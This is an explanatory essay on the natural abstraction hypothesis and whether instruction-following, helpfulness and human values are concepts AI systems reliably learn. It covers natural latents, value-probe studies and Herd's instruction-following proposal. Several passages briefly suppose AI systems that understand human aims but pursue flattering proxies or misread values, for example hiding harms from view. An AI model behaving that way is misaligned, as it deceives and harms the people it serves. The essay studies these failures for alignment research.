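# Are helpfulness and human values natural abstractions?

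## What makes a concept natural, and the three concepts in question

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different minds learning about the same world end up with roughly the same concepts, because some summaries of the world are far more useful than others and capable learners tend to find them. A natural abstraction is a concept that a wide range of learners come to use for this reason. "Tree" and "temperature" are standard examples, since each compresses a great deal of physical detail into the small part that helps predict anything else. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want of them), has developed the hypothesis in a series of essays and papers since about 2020.

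Alignment researchers care whether a concept is natural because of how developers train AI systems. A developer who wants a helpful system cannot write down what helpfulness is, so the developer shows the system examples or rates its answers. These cover a tiny fraction of the situations the system will later meet. If the system already has the right concept, the examples only need to identify it, and the system can apply it to the remaining cases. Otherwise, the system has to learn the concept from the examples alone. The question is whether instruction-following, helpfulness and human values are natural abstractions, and whether one of them is easier than the others for a trained AI system to acquire and keep.

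In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth used a counting argument to illustrate how much the right concepts help a learner. There are 2 to the power of a million possible pictures of a million bits each, so a learner that treated every way of sorting them as equally likely would need roughly that many labelled pictures to learn which ones contain an apple. A baby needs one or two. The baby must therefore start with a short list of things a word could mean, and Wentworth proposes that the list consists of natural abstractions. AISafety.info (2024), which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, applies the same reasoning to AI. If niceness or corrigibility (a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown), for example, is a natural abstraction, developers could teach it with little data even to a system that does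 not yet represent it.

In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) describe a fortunate world in which most advanced AI systems represent human values in a simple way, so that even crude alignment methods might work. They add that if AI systems have no concept of human values, "pointing" is a poor description of what alignment requires.

### From trees to a hypothesis

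Wentworth's tree example, from *Alignment By Default* (2020), involves a simulation that tracks every molecule in a forest. The simulation would predict whatever the forest does, and in that sense contain all the information about its trees, but no single part of it would correspond to a tree. To use it to count or protect the trees, someone would first have to specify which patterns of molecules are trees, and that is the hard part. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some human beings would contain their values, but nothing in it would be labeled as those values.

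Neural networks differ from the simulation. In a fair variety of networks that learned only to predict their data, one neuron, or a simple direction in the activity of a few neurons, responds to trees, although nobody trained the networks to single them out.

Wentworth explains this by how information is lost as it travels. The exact position of each molecule in a tree's trunk affects the rest of the world, but the air between the tree and a distant observer is full of molecules whose motion the observer can't track, and that motion obscures the effect. Only a short summary, such as where the tree stands and how tall it is, remains useful for prediction. A simulation that passes along every detail at every step doesn't need the summary, but any learner with limited capacity does if it has to predict things far from trees. Here, distance can be in space or time, or along a chain of causes.

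Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) gives two further examples of how severe the compression can be. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their starting positions grow until only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are useful for prediction. A gear contains a vast number of vibrating atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number, the gear's angle.

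Wentworth's 2021 statement of the hypothesis has three parts: the world allows short summaries of this kind, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and a wide variety of learners arrive at them. Chan and colleagues split the idea that many learners share their concepts into separate claims, one of which is that most learners draw on the same small set of abstractions. For example, different observers of a gear may track its speed, mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.

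Another claim is that the stock of concepts learners use is roughly discrete. A learner could in principle track a weighted mixture of the gear's speed and its temperature, and varying the weights gives a continuous family of possible concepts. The claim is that learners use speed and temperature, and few of the mixtures in between.

Even so, two learners might draw on different parts of the stock and share no concepts, so the argument also requires that general-purpose learners can acquire all of it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of snow, but forms one after a few examples. Larger minds may still track some things in more detail than a human brain can hold. Finally, humans and machine-learning models must both belong to the class of learners for which all this is true. Wentworth's working guess, as Chan and colleagues report it, was that this class is distributed systems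 produced by local selection pressures, which would include both brains and neural networks.

Discreteness matters a great deal for training a helpful system. If there is one concept of helpfulness and its nearest neighbours are plainly different things, a moderate number of examples will single it out. If there is instead a smooth range of similar concepts that agree on all the training examples but differ elsewhere, the system could end up anywhere in that range, and the developer has no easy way of telling where. The tree detectors are evidence that representing trees is useful to networks, and measurements of similarity between networks bear on the stock of concepts they share, but neither directly shows that there are gaps between those concepts.

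### The natural latent theorem

An old difficulty behind the hypothesis, which philosophers associate with W. V. O. Quine, is that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different inner workings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a modern form of it. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of goals, including goals that take several steps, must contain a model that predicts its surroundings accurately, and that an algorithm can extract this model from the agent's behavior. But the extracted model is expressed in internal variables that might not match any human concept. The survey calls natural latents "a first answer" to this problem and names Eisenstat's theory of condensation as another approach.

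In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that the model uses to explain the observations. Alice's is Λᴬ and Bob's is Λᴮ. The agents make the same predictions, so their models share the joint distribution P(X₁, X₂), but their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent is.

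The setting requires both latents to satisfy mediation: given the latent, the observables are independent of one another.

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, the latent accounts for everything the two observables have to do with each other. The other condition is redundancy, which means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ once one knows Xᵢ, and ε is a small error tolerance, which is zero in the exact case. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

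The temperature of a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container is an approximate natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed molecular states of two chunks of the gas, some distance apart. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy very nearly holds. Mediation holds because, once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk don't help predict the motions in the other.

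Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "if" half uses a lemma that any mediating latent determines every redundant latent. For the exact case, suppose a quantity R can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given the value of a mediating latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent as well. But they always agree, and two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so R has a single value for each value of the latent. Bob's latent mediates by assumption and Alice's is redundant, so Bob's determines Alice's.

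For the "only if" half, Bob can use X₁ itself as a latent, since once X₁ is known, X₂ can't help predict it. He can also use X₂. If Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In the gas, Bob might record every molecule in the first chunk, or he might track the temperature along with irrelevant facts. Alice can recover the temperature from either. If Alice had chosen the full molecular record as her latent, mediation would still hold, but Bob could not reconstruct the record if he knew only the temperature. So a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the observables, and also the largest piece of information that each observable carries in full. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

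Exact cases are rare in practice, so it matters that the theorem tolerates error. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Unless the bias is close to one half, the two batches almost always have the same majority. Averaged over all biases, a person who has seen only one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The lemma's bound is twice that, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority on average, compared with one bit for an even guess.

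### What the theorem leaves open

Two agents who meet the conditions can translate between their concepts, but the conditions may not hold for a given concept, and a natural latent need not exist. Two observables have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined completely from either one alone and accounts for everything they have in common. Many pairs of things are related without sharing such a quantity.

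The agents must also make the same predictions about the observables and divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, though they may disagree about everything else. An AI system that predicts people's later regrets much better than people do would not agree with them on those observables, so the guarantee would not apply in a case where one might want to compare the system's idea of a person's interests with the person's own.

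A looser version of redundancy lets the latent keep some randomness of its own. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a post that tried to connect the two versions, gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. Once you have looked at the mirror, checking for goose pimples may add almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still do not know it exactly. The temperature is then a "stochastic" natural latent, while the theorem needs a "deterministic" one, such as whether the temperature is on the side of the threshold where the mirror fogs. Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. The proof in the 2025 post contained an invalid step, but a new proof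 followed in August 2026. The result makes the theorem apply more widely. In a post that accompanied *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that they had earlier accepted the messier stochastic version because it was more general.

The 2025 theorem answers some of the criticisms that Chan and colleagues published in 2023. They objected that the results of the time concerned infinite limits, such as the information that survives at unlimited distance, whereas ordinary concepts apply at moderate distances. For example, how fast a gear turns matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorem works with two observables and a stated error, so it needs no such limit.

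Their complaint about the choice of variables still has force. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions contain redundant information. Describing the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles can remove that redundancy. Physicists use both descriptions. Influences in our universe travel through neighbouring regions, so space and time suggest a natural way to divide up a gas. They help less with a human life, where it is unclear whether the pieces should be days, decisions, relationships or whole persons.

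Encoding is a more serious gap for anyone hoping to find a concept inside a model. Information theory treats a message and a scrambled copy of it as equivalent if the scrambling is reversible, even if reversing it would take longer than the age of the universe. Chan and colleagues concluded that a complete theory would have to address how learners represent abstractions as well as what information they keep. The 2025 theorem does not address representation, so Alice's concept may be a function of Bob's internal state even if there is no practical way to compute that function, let alone a single direction in a neural network that represents the concept.

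The theory also hasn't shown that learners will settle on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that can use only limited information to make predictions will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, and that one with unreliable inputs will tend to rely on information it can get from several sources. This is plausible, but they do not prove it. Chan and colleagues' earlier warning against treating the theorems as much evidence for the hypothesis still applies here. Evidence that any particular concept is natural has to come mostly from observing what learners do.

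### The three concepts

Instruction-following here means doing what the principal meant by an instruction, and checking when that is unclear. The principal is the person or body whose instructions the system is supposed to follow. Helpfulness means serving the aims of the person being helped, including unstated aims. Human values are what people care about for its own sake.

Suppose a manager tells an AI system to delete the old customer files. A system that follows instructions works out which files the manager means, asks for clarification if "old" is ambiguous, and deletes them. A helpful system might first mention that the tax authorities can demand some of those records for several more years, because the manager presumably wants to stay out of trouble but didn't think to say so. A system that acted on human values would also weigh the interests of people outside the conversation, such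 as a customer who needs one of the files to prove a claim. In easy cases all three systems would act the same way, so a learner cannot infer from those cases alone which concept the developer intended.

"Human values" is the least precise of the terms. It can mean stated values, which people say they hold; revealed values, which an observer infers from their choices; or idealised values, which people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. A smoker who wants to quit has a stated value that conflicts with a revealed one, and we need a theory to determine which the smoker would keep after learning more and thinking longer. Evidence that a model represents stated values therefore doesn't show that it represents revealed or idealised ones.

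The three concepts also differ from "tree" in a way that matters for the theory, because none of them refers to a kind of object. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth notes that values are properties of an object, the human being, somewhat as branching patterns are properties of trees. Instruction-following and helpfulness are relations between a person and an agent. Chan and colleagues observe that concepts such as agency seem closer to mathematical abstractions than to physical ones like "tree", and that existing work on natural abstractions does not directly cover them. Instruction-following may well be another such concept.

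To apply the theorem to helpfulness, one would have to choose the observables. An obvious choice is one person's separate requests, with the person's aims as the latent. Mediation then looks reasonable, because once those aims are known, one request might add little information about the next. Redundancy looks doubtful, since a single request rarely reveals what a person is after. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die suggests a partial remedy. One roll gives little information about the bias, but any 500 rolls give a lot, so the bias is close to a natural latent between two halves of a long series. By analogy, a person's aims could be natural over long stretches of their conduct and far from natural over single messages. The amount of a person's conduct that a model sees would then matter a good deal.

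### Base models, post-training and three separate claims

Current models are trained mostly on text. An AI assistant begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. At each point in an enormous body of writing, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or pieces of words. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that whatever came next would have received a higher probability. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Because its training text is full of characters, it can also simulate characters, which are called personas.

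Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers commonly start by training the model on sample conversations that show the kind of answer they want. Then they have it produce its own answers and reinforce the ones that score well. The scores may come from human raters, another model that imitates such raters, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Every score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the trainer wants. This process makes one persona, the Assistant, the model's default.

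The two stages correspond closely to the route that *Alignment By Default* describes, in which a model learns concepts by learning to predict, and later training on imperfect data selects one of them. Wentworth thought the first step was fairly likely to succeed for human values but the whole route was rather unlikely to, which suggests that much can go wrong between having a concept and being governed by it.

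It therefore helps to separate three claims. The first is that a model represents a concept, meaning that some pattern in its internal activity encodes helpfulness, or what a person values, in a form researchers can find and read. Evidence for this claim comes from inside a single model. A base model could have such a pattern just because continuing a story about a conscientious butler requires one.

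A different claim is that different models represent the same concept, so that a researcher who finds it in one model could translate it into the terms of another, or into human terms. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns this claim, and testing it requires comparing models. Two models could each have a clear internal marker for "helpful answer" that applies to different answers, for instance if only one model's marker included flattery.

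The last claim is that a model acts on the concept, meaning that the concept steers its behavior, including in situations unlike its training. A competent swindler, for example, understands very well what the victim wants but uses that understanding to steal from them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about agents that make predictions, so it would apply equally to the swindler and the victim's best friend.

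## The case that human values are a natural abstraction

The first half of *Alignment By Default* gives the best-known argument that an AI system will learn human values just by learning to predict the world. People's values affect what they do, so any model that predicts people well enough must contain those values, as a molecule-by-molecule simulation would. Wentworth therefore regards learning the values as the easy part and identifying which pattern in the model represents them as the hard part. A developer would have to identify that pattern to make a system pursue human values.

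Networks trained only for prediction learned a simple encoding of "tree", and Wentworth extends the argument from trees to people. The concept "human" summarises the information about one human that helps predict other humans far away, which makes it natural in the same way as "tree". That information divides, at least roughly, into components. A branching pattern is one component of "tree", and Wentworth expects what humans value to be one component of "human". If a network has a simple encoding of "human", it may well have a simple encoding of human values too.

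Wentworth put the chance at about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple encoding of human values. Wentworth's main doubt was about how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves. The 70% covers only whether a system represents human values. Wentworth gave only 10–20% to the next step, in which later training on an imperfect proxy leads the system to use the encoded values, and about 10% to the whole route.

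The step from "human" to "values" looks like the weak one. A summary, like the simulation, can carry information about something without having a part that corresponds to it. A person's behaviour depends on values, beliefs, habits and abilities together, and a compact model might track useful mixtures of these, such as "tends to avoid arguments", without separating out the values. Wentworth also concedes that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object values are, so researchers might look at the encoding and fail to recognise it.

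Language models strengthen the case in one respect, because they learn from text written by people and mostly about people. *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a forum post that invites objections, considers a model that has learned to predict the whole internet. Many conversations are about kindness, honour, curiosity or betrayal, and many more involve them implicitly. According to the post, it is hard to think of a simpler set of concepts that would predict so much of what people do, so this model should learn "fairness" just as a model of forests would learn "tree". Its concept of fairness would be fuzzy, but so is the one people have.

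### Values inside language models

Experiments support at least part of this. Several teams have used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges basic values such as benevolence, achievement and conformity in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether language models reproduce the circle. For each of 20 values they collected questions with two answers, one that expresses the value and one that is neutral. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of answer gives a direction for that value. The team then measured how similar each pair of directions was, after subtracting what all 20 had in common. If the model follows the theory, two values k steps apart on the circle should have a similarity of

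cos(k × 18°)

which falls from 1 for a value compared with itself to −1 for values on opposite sides.

In a base model with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarity was 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings are identical. A variant of the method that breaks the activity down into more specific features reached 0.51. The correlation rose with model size in both model families where the team tested the effect of size. When the team pushed a model along one value's direction, the model also became more likely to choose answers expressing neighbouring values and less likely to choose answers expressing opposing ones.

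A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The paper's p-value, below one in ten trillion, overstates the certainty because the calculation treats 190 pairs of values as independent, though they all come from only 20 directions. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the correlations dropped to 0.24 and 0.33, so post-training seems to have weakened the structure the base model had learned. Directions that the team found by optimising for the desired answers steered the model about as well but showed no significant relation to the circle, so a direction can evidently control answers about benevolence without being the model's concept of benevolence.

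Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested whether language models connect abstract values with concrete situations. They trained linear probes, detectors that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, on abstract descriptions of ten values such as curiosity and equality. In all six models they studied, the probes also responded to stories that involve a value without naming it, such as one in which children spend hours on a faded diary they found in the attic. Adding a value's direction to a model's activity changed its decisions in concrete cases, but not its judgments about which abstract descriptions were relevant to the value. One weakness is that another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the descriptions and scored their words for relevance, so the probes may partly recover GPT-4o's representation of these values.

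Other work also supports this view. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes probes that detect ten of Schwartz's values about equally well in different models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reports that the directions for ten values in an instruction-tuned model formed clusters matching Schwartz's four broader groups.

These are all concepts of particular values, which a model needs to follow a story about a curious child or a debate about equality. Wentworth's estimate was about what people value, which also depends on how much weight they give each value. Two people can agree about which values conflict and still rank them in opposite orders. A model could therefore reproduce Schwartz's circle perfectly and still have no single encoding of what humans want.

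### From values to the things people value

In later comments, Wentworth drew a distinction that *Alignment By Default* had not made clear. Wentworth endorses the claim that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions, but is agnostic about whether "human values" are themselves a natural abstraction. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about quantum fields. Wentworth explained that the 70% had referred to the claim about inputs together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and raised the figure to at least 85%. The essay had assigned the 70% to a simple encoding of human values, so people who quote the number for that claim are using a figure that Wentworth no longer attaches to it.

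For example, salt, lemon and crispness may all be natural concepts that any student of food would learn, but a cook's rule for ranking dishes is specific to that cook.

The distinction goes back to a difficulty that Wentworth set out in *The Pointers Problem*. Imagine an idealised person who chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)]

Here X is the state of the world as the person's own mental model describes it, u measures how good that state is, and E is the average over what the person considers possible. Almost everything in X is a latent variable. The person's eyes receive light, from which the person infers trees, friends and the happiness of friends. People want their friends to actually be happy, and would object if their friends only looked happy. But "friend" and "happy" are concepts in a person's model, and they may not correspond to anything outside it. For example, someone who values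 the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, an AI system can't make them happier.

The essay shows how this can go wrong even when the concepts correspond to something. Suppose an AI system learns a person's values by showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some worlds, a genocide is under way in a remote country. The person would hate that, but ranks those worlds normally because the pictures don't show it. The few pictures of mass graves come mostly from news reports, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

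Having people rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they would then have to predict the consequences themselves. That takes more processing power and a more accurate model of the world than they have. They may even lack the necessary concepts, as a premodern thinker would if the action involved genetic engineering. So a system that relies on the human's model of the world inherits that model's mistakes. If the system relies on its own model instead, u may not apply to anything in it.

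If the things people care about are natural abstractions, a system with a far better model of the world would still have counterparts of "tree" and "friend", and could apply u to the real things. This would be valuable even if human values themselves are not natural, since a person could still talk to the system about trees and friends and expect it to understand. But the system couldn't work out what u is just from having these concepts.

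Alignment might need only a target narrower than human values. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) describes looking through an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and directing the system's search for solutions at it. Wentworth's intuition is that niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values to be natural abstractions, but Wentworth isn't highly confident and accepts alignment researcher Nate Soares's point that the human versions may be specific to an environment populated mainly by human minds.

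Honesty shows what that restriction might look like. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, observes that ant poison works by deceiving ants, which carry it home as food, yet we would hardly call the person who put it down dishonest, probably because we don't think of ants as agents we communicate with. If honesty only makes sense between agents of roughly similar standing, a much more capable AI system could have the concept and not apply it to us. The post itself criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely dealing with the concepts of friendship, loyalty or goodness. Judgements about which of those concepts are natural, including Wentworth's, therefore rest mostly on intuition.

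### Natural for which learner?

Human values seem unlikely to be a natural abstraction, because they are largely a collection of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees are also an accident of evolution, with messy biology, yet "tree" is a natural abstraction because the concept sums up what you can learn about other trees from one tree. This answers the objection, since a pattern's origin doesn't matter once there are many copies of it. But the case for human values then depends on how much you can learn about other people's values by examining one person's, as you can learn a great deal about other oaks by examining one.

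Whether a learner forms a concept of human values also depends on what it studies. A learner that observes modern people will probably form some concept of what they value, but one that studied the universe at large, animals, or even medieval people would have no reason to arrive at twenty-first-century values. Similarly, any civilisation would presumably have the concept of a sphere, but only one that had dealings with humans would need a concept of the human outline.

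The weaker kind of naturalness is enough to get a concept of human values into a model, because developers train their models on human text. It is not enough to make an advanced system adopt those values of its own accord. Humans grew up surrounded by natural abstractions, such as stars, without coming to value having as many of them as possible. Critics infer that an AI system trained among human concepts would likewise come to value some odd mixture of them. Others reply that people take most of their values from the culture around them, and that developers control a model's training data far more closely than evolution controlled ours.

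### Two cultures

Wentworth considers cultural differences the main kind of argument against treating human values as a natural abstraction. The conditions for a natural latent let us work out how much such differences weaken the claim.

Suppose cultures A and B each answer a long list of yes-or-no moral questions, where yes and no are equally likely beforehand. X₁ is A's list of answers and X₂ is B's. The cultures agree on 80% of the questions, but nobody can tell which ones. Each question has a 20% chance of being a disagreement, whatever happens on the others. Someone who knows A's answer to a question then has this much uncertainty about B's:

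−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

Without A's answer the uncertainty would be one bit, so 80% agreement removes only about 0.28 bits per question.

No exact natural latent exists in this situation. Wentworth and Lorell point out that exact redundancy requires two functions for which f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty, since the latent must be the same whichever list it is computed from. Here any list from A can occur with any list from B, even its complete opposite, so f₁ of each A list must equal f₂ of every B list, and both functions must be constant. A constant explains none of the agreement between the cultures, so mediation fails. Using A's entire list as the latent would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because B's list would leave 0.72 bits per question unknown, or 72 bits over 100 questions.

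Now suppose that everyone knows which 80% of the questions the cultures agree on, and that their answers to the rest are unrelated. The agreed answers then form an exact natural latent. Either list reveals them, which gives redundancy, and once they are known the two sets of remaining answers are independent, which gives mediation. Two learners that make the same predictions about both cultures could each recover the agreed answers from the other's latent, provided that latent satisfies mediation. (Unrelated answers still match half the time, so a survey of 100 questions would find about 90 matches here. A survey that found 80 would correspond to 60 questions of real agreement.)

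If B instead gave the opposite of A's answer to every remaining question, each list would completely determine the other, and the full list would be a natural latent. The theorem is about translating between concepts, and it is easy to translate between cultures that reliably disagree.

Disagreements might also be random departures from a shared principle. Suppose the answers to 25 of the questions depend on a principle that the two cultures either both hold or both lack, and each culture's answer to each question independently has an 89% chance of matching what holding or lacking the principle implies. The cultures would again agree on about 80% of these questions, because 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80. But we could tell from the majority of either culture's 25 answers whether both hold the principle, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error. The principle would be very close to a natural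 latent even though no single answer is.

The rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence by itself. Human values could be natural at the level of broad principles but not at the level of verdicts, and an AI system needs verdicts to decide what to do.

### One concept or many

Steiner (2022) raises a different worry in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, the fourth post in the series *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*. Steiner argues that people have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own building blocks, and that more than one of the resulting concepts is called "human values". If any of these is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then rule out most of the unintended concepts, but a developer would have to rule out the rest by choosing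 examples carefully and judging the results by high standards.

The shared name is not evidence of a single concept. A commenter on *Wittgenstein's Language Games* points out that words and concepts don't match one to one, so what people have words for is only a rough guide to which abstractions are natural.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learners favour it more strongly and encode it more simply, so AI systems will mostly use the most natural concept in a cluster of similar concepts. For human values, the author tentatively guesses that this is a minimal core of what the various good candidates have in common. One commenter objected that this grants Steiner's point, since the system would learn something other than the values we wanted it to have. Another asked what such a core would be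 good for, and the reply was that a powerful system could safely pursue it.

In the two-cultures example, the agreed answers are such a core. Every sensible concept of human values counts torturing a child as bad, but the candidates differ on whether to sell a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit, and a system that had only the core would have no guidance there. Whether pursuing the core would be safe depends on what the system did with everything the core leaves open, and the reply gives no argument about that. A comment on Steiner's post suggests that it might be enough if natural abstractions covered only a single technical task, including what it means to finish the job without strange side effects and then shut down safely.

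### Stated, revealed and idealised values

The smoker's conflict between stated and revealed values is a problem for every method of learning values from data. A model trained on text learns mostly from what people say about their values, and people have reasons to describe themselves flatteringly. A system that treated those descriptions as accurate might produce many public displays of virtue but do little to improve anyone's life. The probes and directions in language models probably have the same limitation, since they come from questionnaires, arguments and written descriptions.

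Behaviour is a poor substitute for values. People make mistakes, and *The Pointers Problem* shows that even a perfectly rational person's choices would leave their values underdetermined. You may care whether a stranger on another continent is happy, but if nothing you do affects that stranger, none of your choices can show it. Choices also depend on what people believe, so they cannot show how someone would choose if their false beliefs were corrected. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, in which a system has to predict the rest of a person's values from the small sample that their actions reveal.

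One response is to treat both speech and behaviour as evidence of values that are distinct from either. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* starts from the observation that people learn about their own values. Someone may plan for years to become a lawyer and discover within a month that the work doesn't interest them. On this account, people learn what they value from the brain's reward signal, which makes experiences feel good or bad. The signal is evidence about their values and is distinct from the values themselves.

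It is less clear what the evidence is about. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that values are fictional in the way Harry Potter is. He does not exist, but readers can discover new things about him and use what they know to predict what comes next in the book. Likewise, values need not correspond to any physical thing for people to learn about them and use them to make predictions.

Two learners with the same evidence will agree wherever that evidence settles the question, which favours the natural abstraction view. Two careful readers of the Harry Potter books, for example, will agree about Harry's scar, but they can't settle what his great-grandmother ate for breakfast. The evidence may not settle people's idealised values either. Two learners could agree on everything a person has ever said, done and felt, and still extrapolate to different idealised values. Idealised values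 also depend on how people reflect on their own values, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, doubts that an AI system would share such reflective concepts at all.

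## The case that instruction-following is a simpler concept than human values

A person can ask someone to book a flight without first settling what people would value on reflection. Alignment researcher Seth Herd uses this point in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can learn and reason about any topic and has goals of its own. Herd proposes making "do what I mean and check" the system's one central goal. The system should carry out its principal's instructions as the principal meant them, and ask first when the meaning is uncertain or the consequences are large.

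Herd's model for this is a good employee. When the boss first asks for a report, the employee says which report they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If the boss wants higher sales of one product, the employee doesn't get them by taking customers from the company's other product. Even if the employee is certain that the boss, deep down, wants a holiday, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking. If the job is to create a European division, the employee shows the boss possible plans before committing to any, because each would open some opportunities and close others.

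The target therefore refers to the principal's current intent and doesn't spell out what is good. A system built to learn values works out what you want and brings it about, whereas Herd's learns only what you tend to mean by what you say. Developers wouldn't need to solve ethics before switching it on. They could start with improvements that are easy to agree on and leave decisions about the far future for later.

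Herd gives two reasons to think this is feasible. First, Herd estimates that language models already understand what people mean more than 90% of the time. They learn this by predicting text, so the remaining job is to make the system act on what it understands. Second, the principal can correct errors by giving further instructions. The principal can tell the system to be truthful, ask how it would interpret various commands, re-engineer it if the answers are bad, and repeat this as it becomes more capable. Herd thinks a roughly right system could help its developers make it fully right this way, if it takes months or years to go from near-human to superhuman ability.

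### Four separate claims

The argument is that instruction-following is shorter to specify than human values, easier to learn from examples, easier to check, and more tolerant of error. Some of these claims could be true and others false, and not all of them are about naturalness.

"Do what the principal means" and "do what people value" are both short phrases, but each refers to something complicated without describing it. A short phrase only helps a learner that already has the concepts in it, so brevity is at best indirect evidence that those concepts are natural. If instruction-following is simpler, it is because what someone meant by a particular sentence is usually more definite than what they value.

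The claim about learning from examples is the closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Herd's 90% figure is relevant to that claim, but it is only an impression, and it covers understanding instructions, not acting on them. Herd concedes that no human has a central goal of doing what someone else says. Training text contains many helpful characters, but perhaps very few with that goal.

How easily people can check whether a system followed an instruction depends mostly on the task. Someone who asks for an alphabetical list can see whether they got one, and they are the authority on what they meant. Nobody can check in the same way whether a system has correctly worked out humanity's idealised values. But instruction-following has less of an advantage when results are hard to judge. A commenter on Herd's post gives the examples of which politician to elect and whether an alignment method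 will still work on a superintelligence. People can't quickly find out who is right about these, so they may reward the answers they like, even if they told the system to be truthful.

Whether a concept tolerates errors has no bearing on whether it is natural. A rule such as "stop whenever the red lamp is on" would make many mistakes survivable, but no learner would come up with it unprompted. Tolerance matters because it lets developers manage with a less accurate concept, so someone could accept all of Herd's practical case and still doubt that instruction-following is a natural abstraction.

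### The door and the company

The redundancy condition is one way to test how natural a request is. Suppose several listeners hear the same instruction and, without conferring, each write down what they think the speaker is asking for. The observables are their notes, and the latent is the request, meaning everything that would have to be true for the speaker to be satisfied. Redundancy holds if each note alone is enough to work out the request.

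In a cold room with one open door, "Close the door" is easy to understand. If two doors are open and either might be meant, one question removes the single bit of uncertainty. Nobody would mention that the door should close without trapping the cat, or that the doorway shouldn't be bricked up, but the speaker and listeners all take these things for granted.

"Make my company succeed" is different. Suppose that what the founder would count as success depends on ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether to sell to a larger rival or cut staff to survive a bad year, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each listener guesses the founder's preference correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. As in the example of the two cultures, that leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per choice, or 7.2 bits in all. A listener gets all ten choices right with probability

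0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

and two listeners write identical notes with probability

(0.8² + 0.2²)¹⁰ = 0.68¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

So redundancy fails badly. The listeners could ask the founder about all ten choices, but a real company faces thousands, and nobody can list most of them in advance. The founder may have no preference yet about some of them, so there is nothing to recover until the question prompts the founder to form one.

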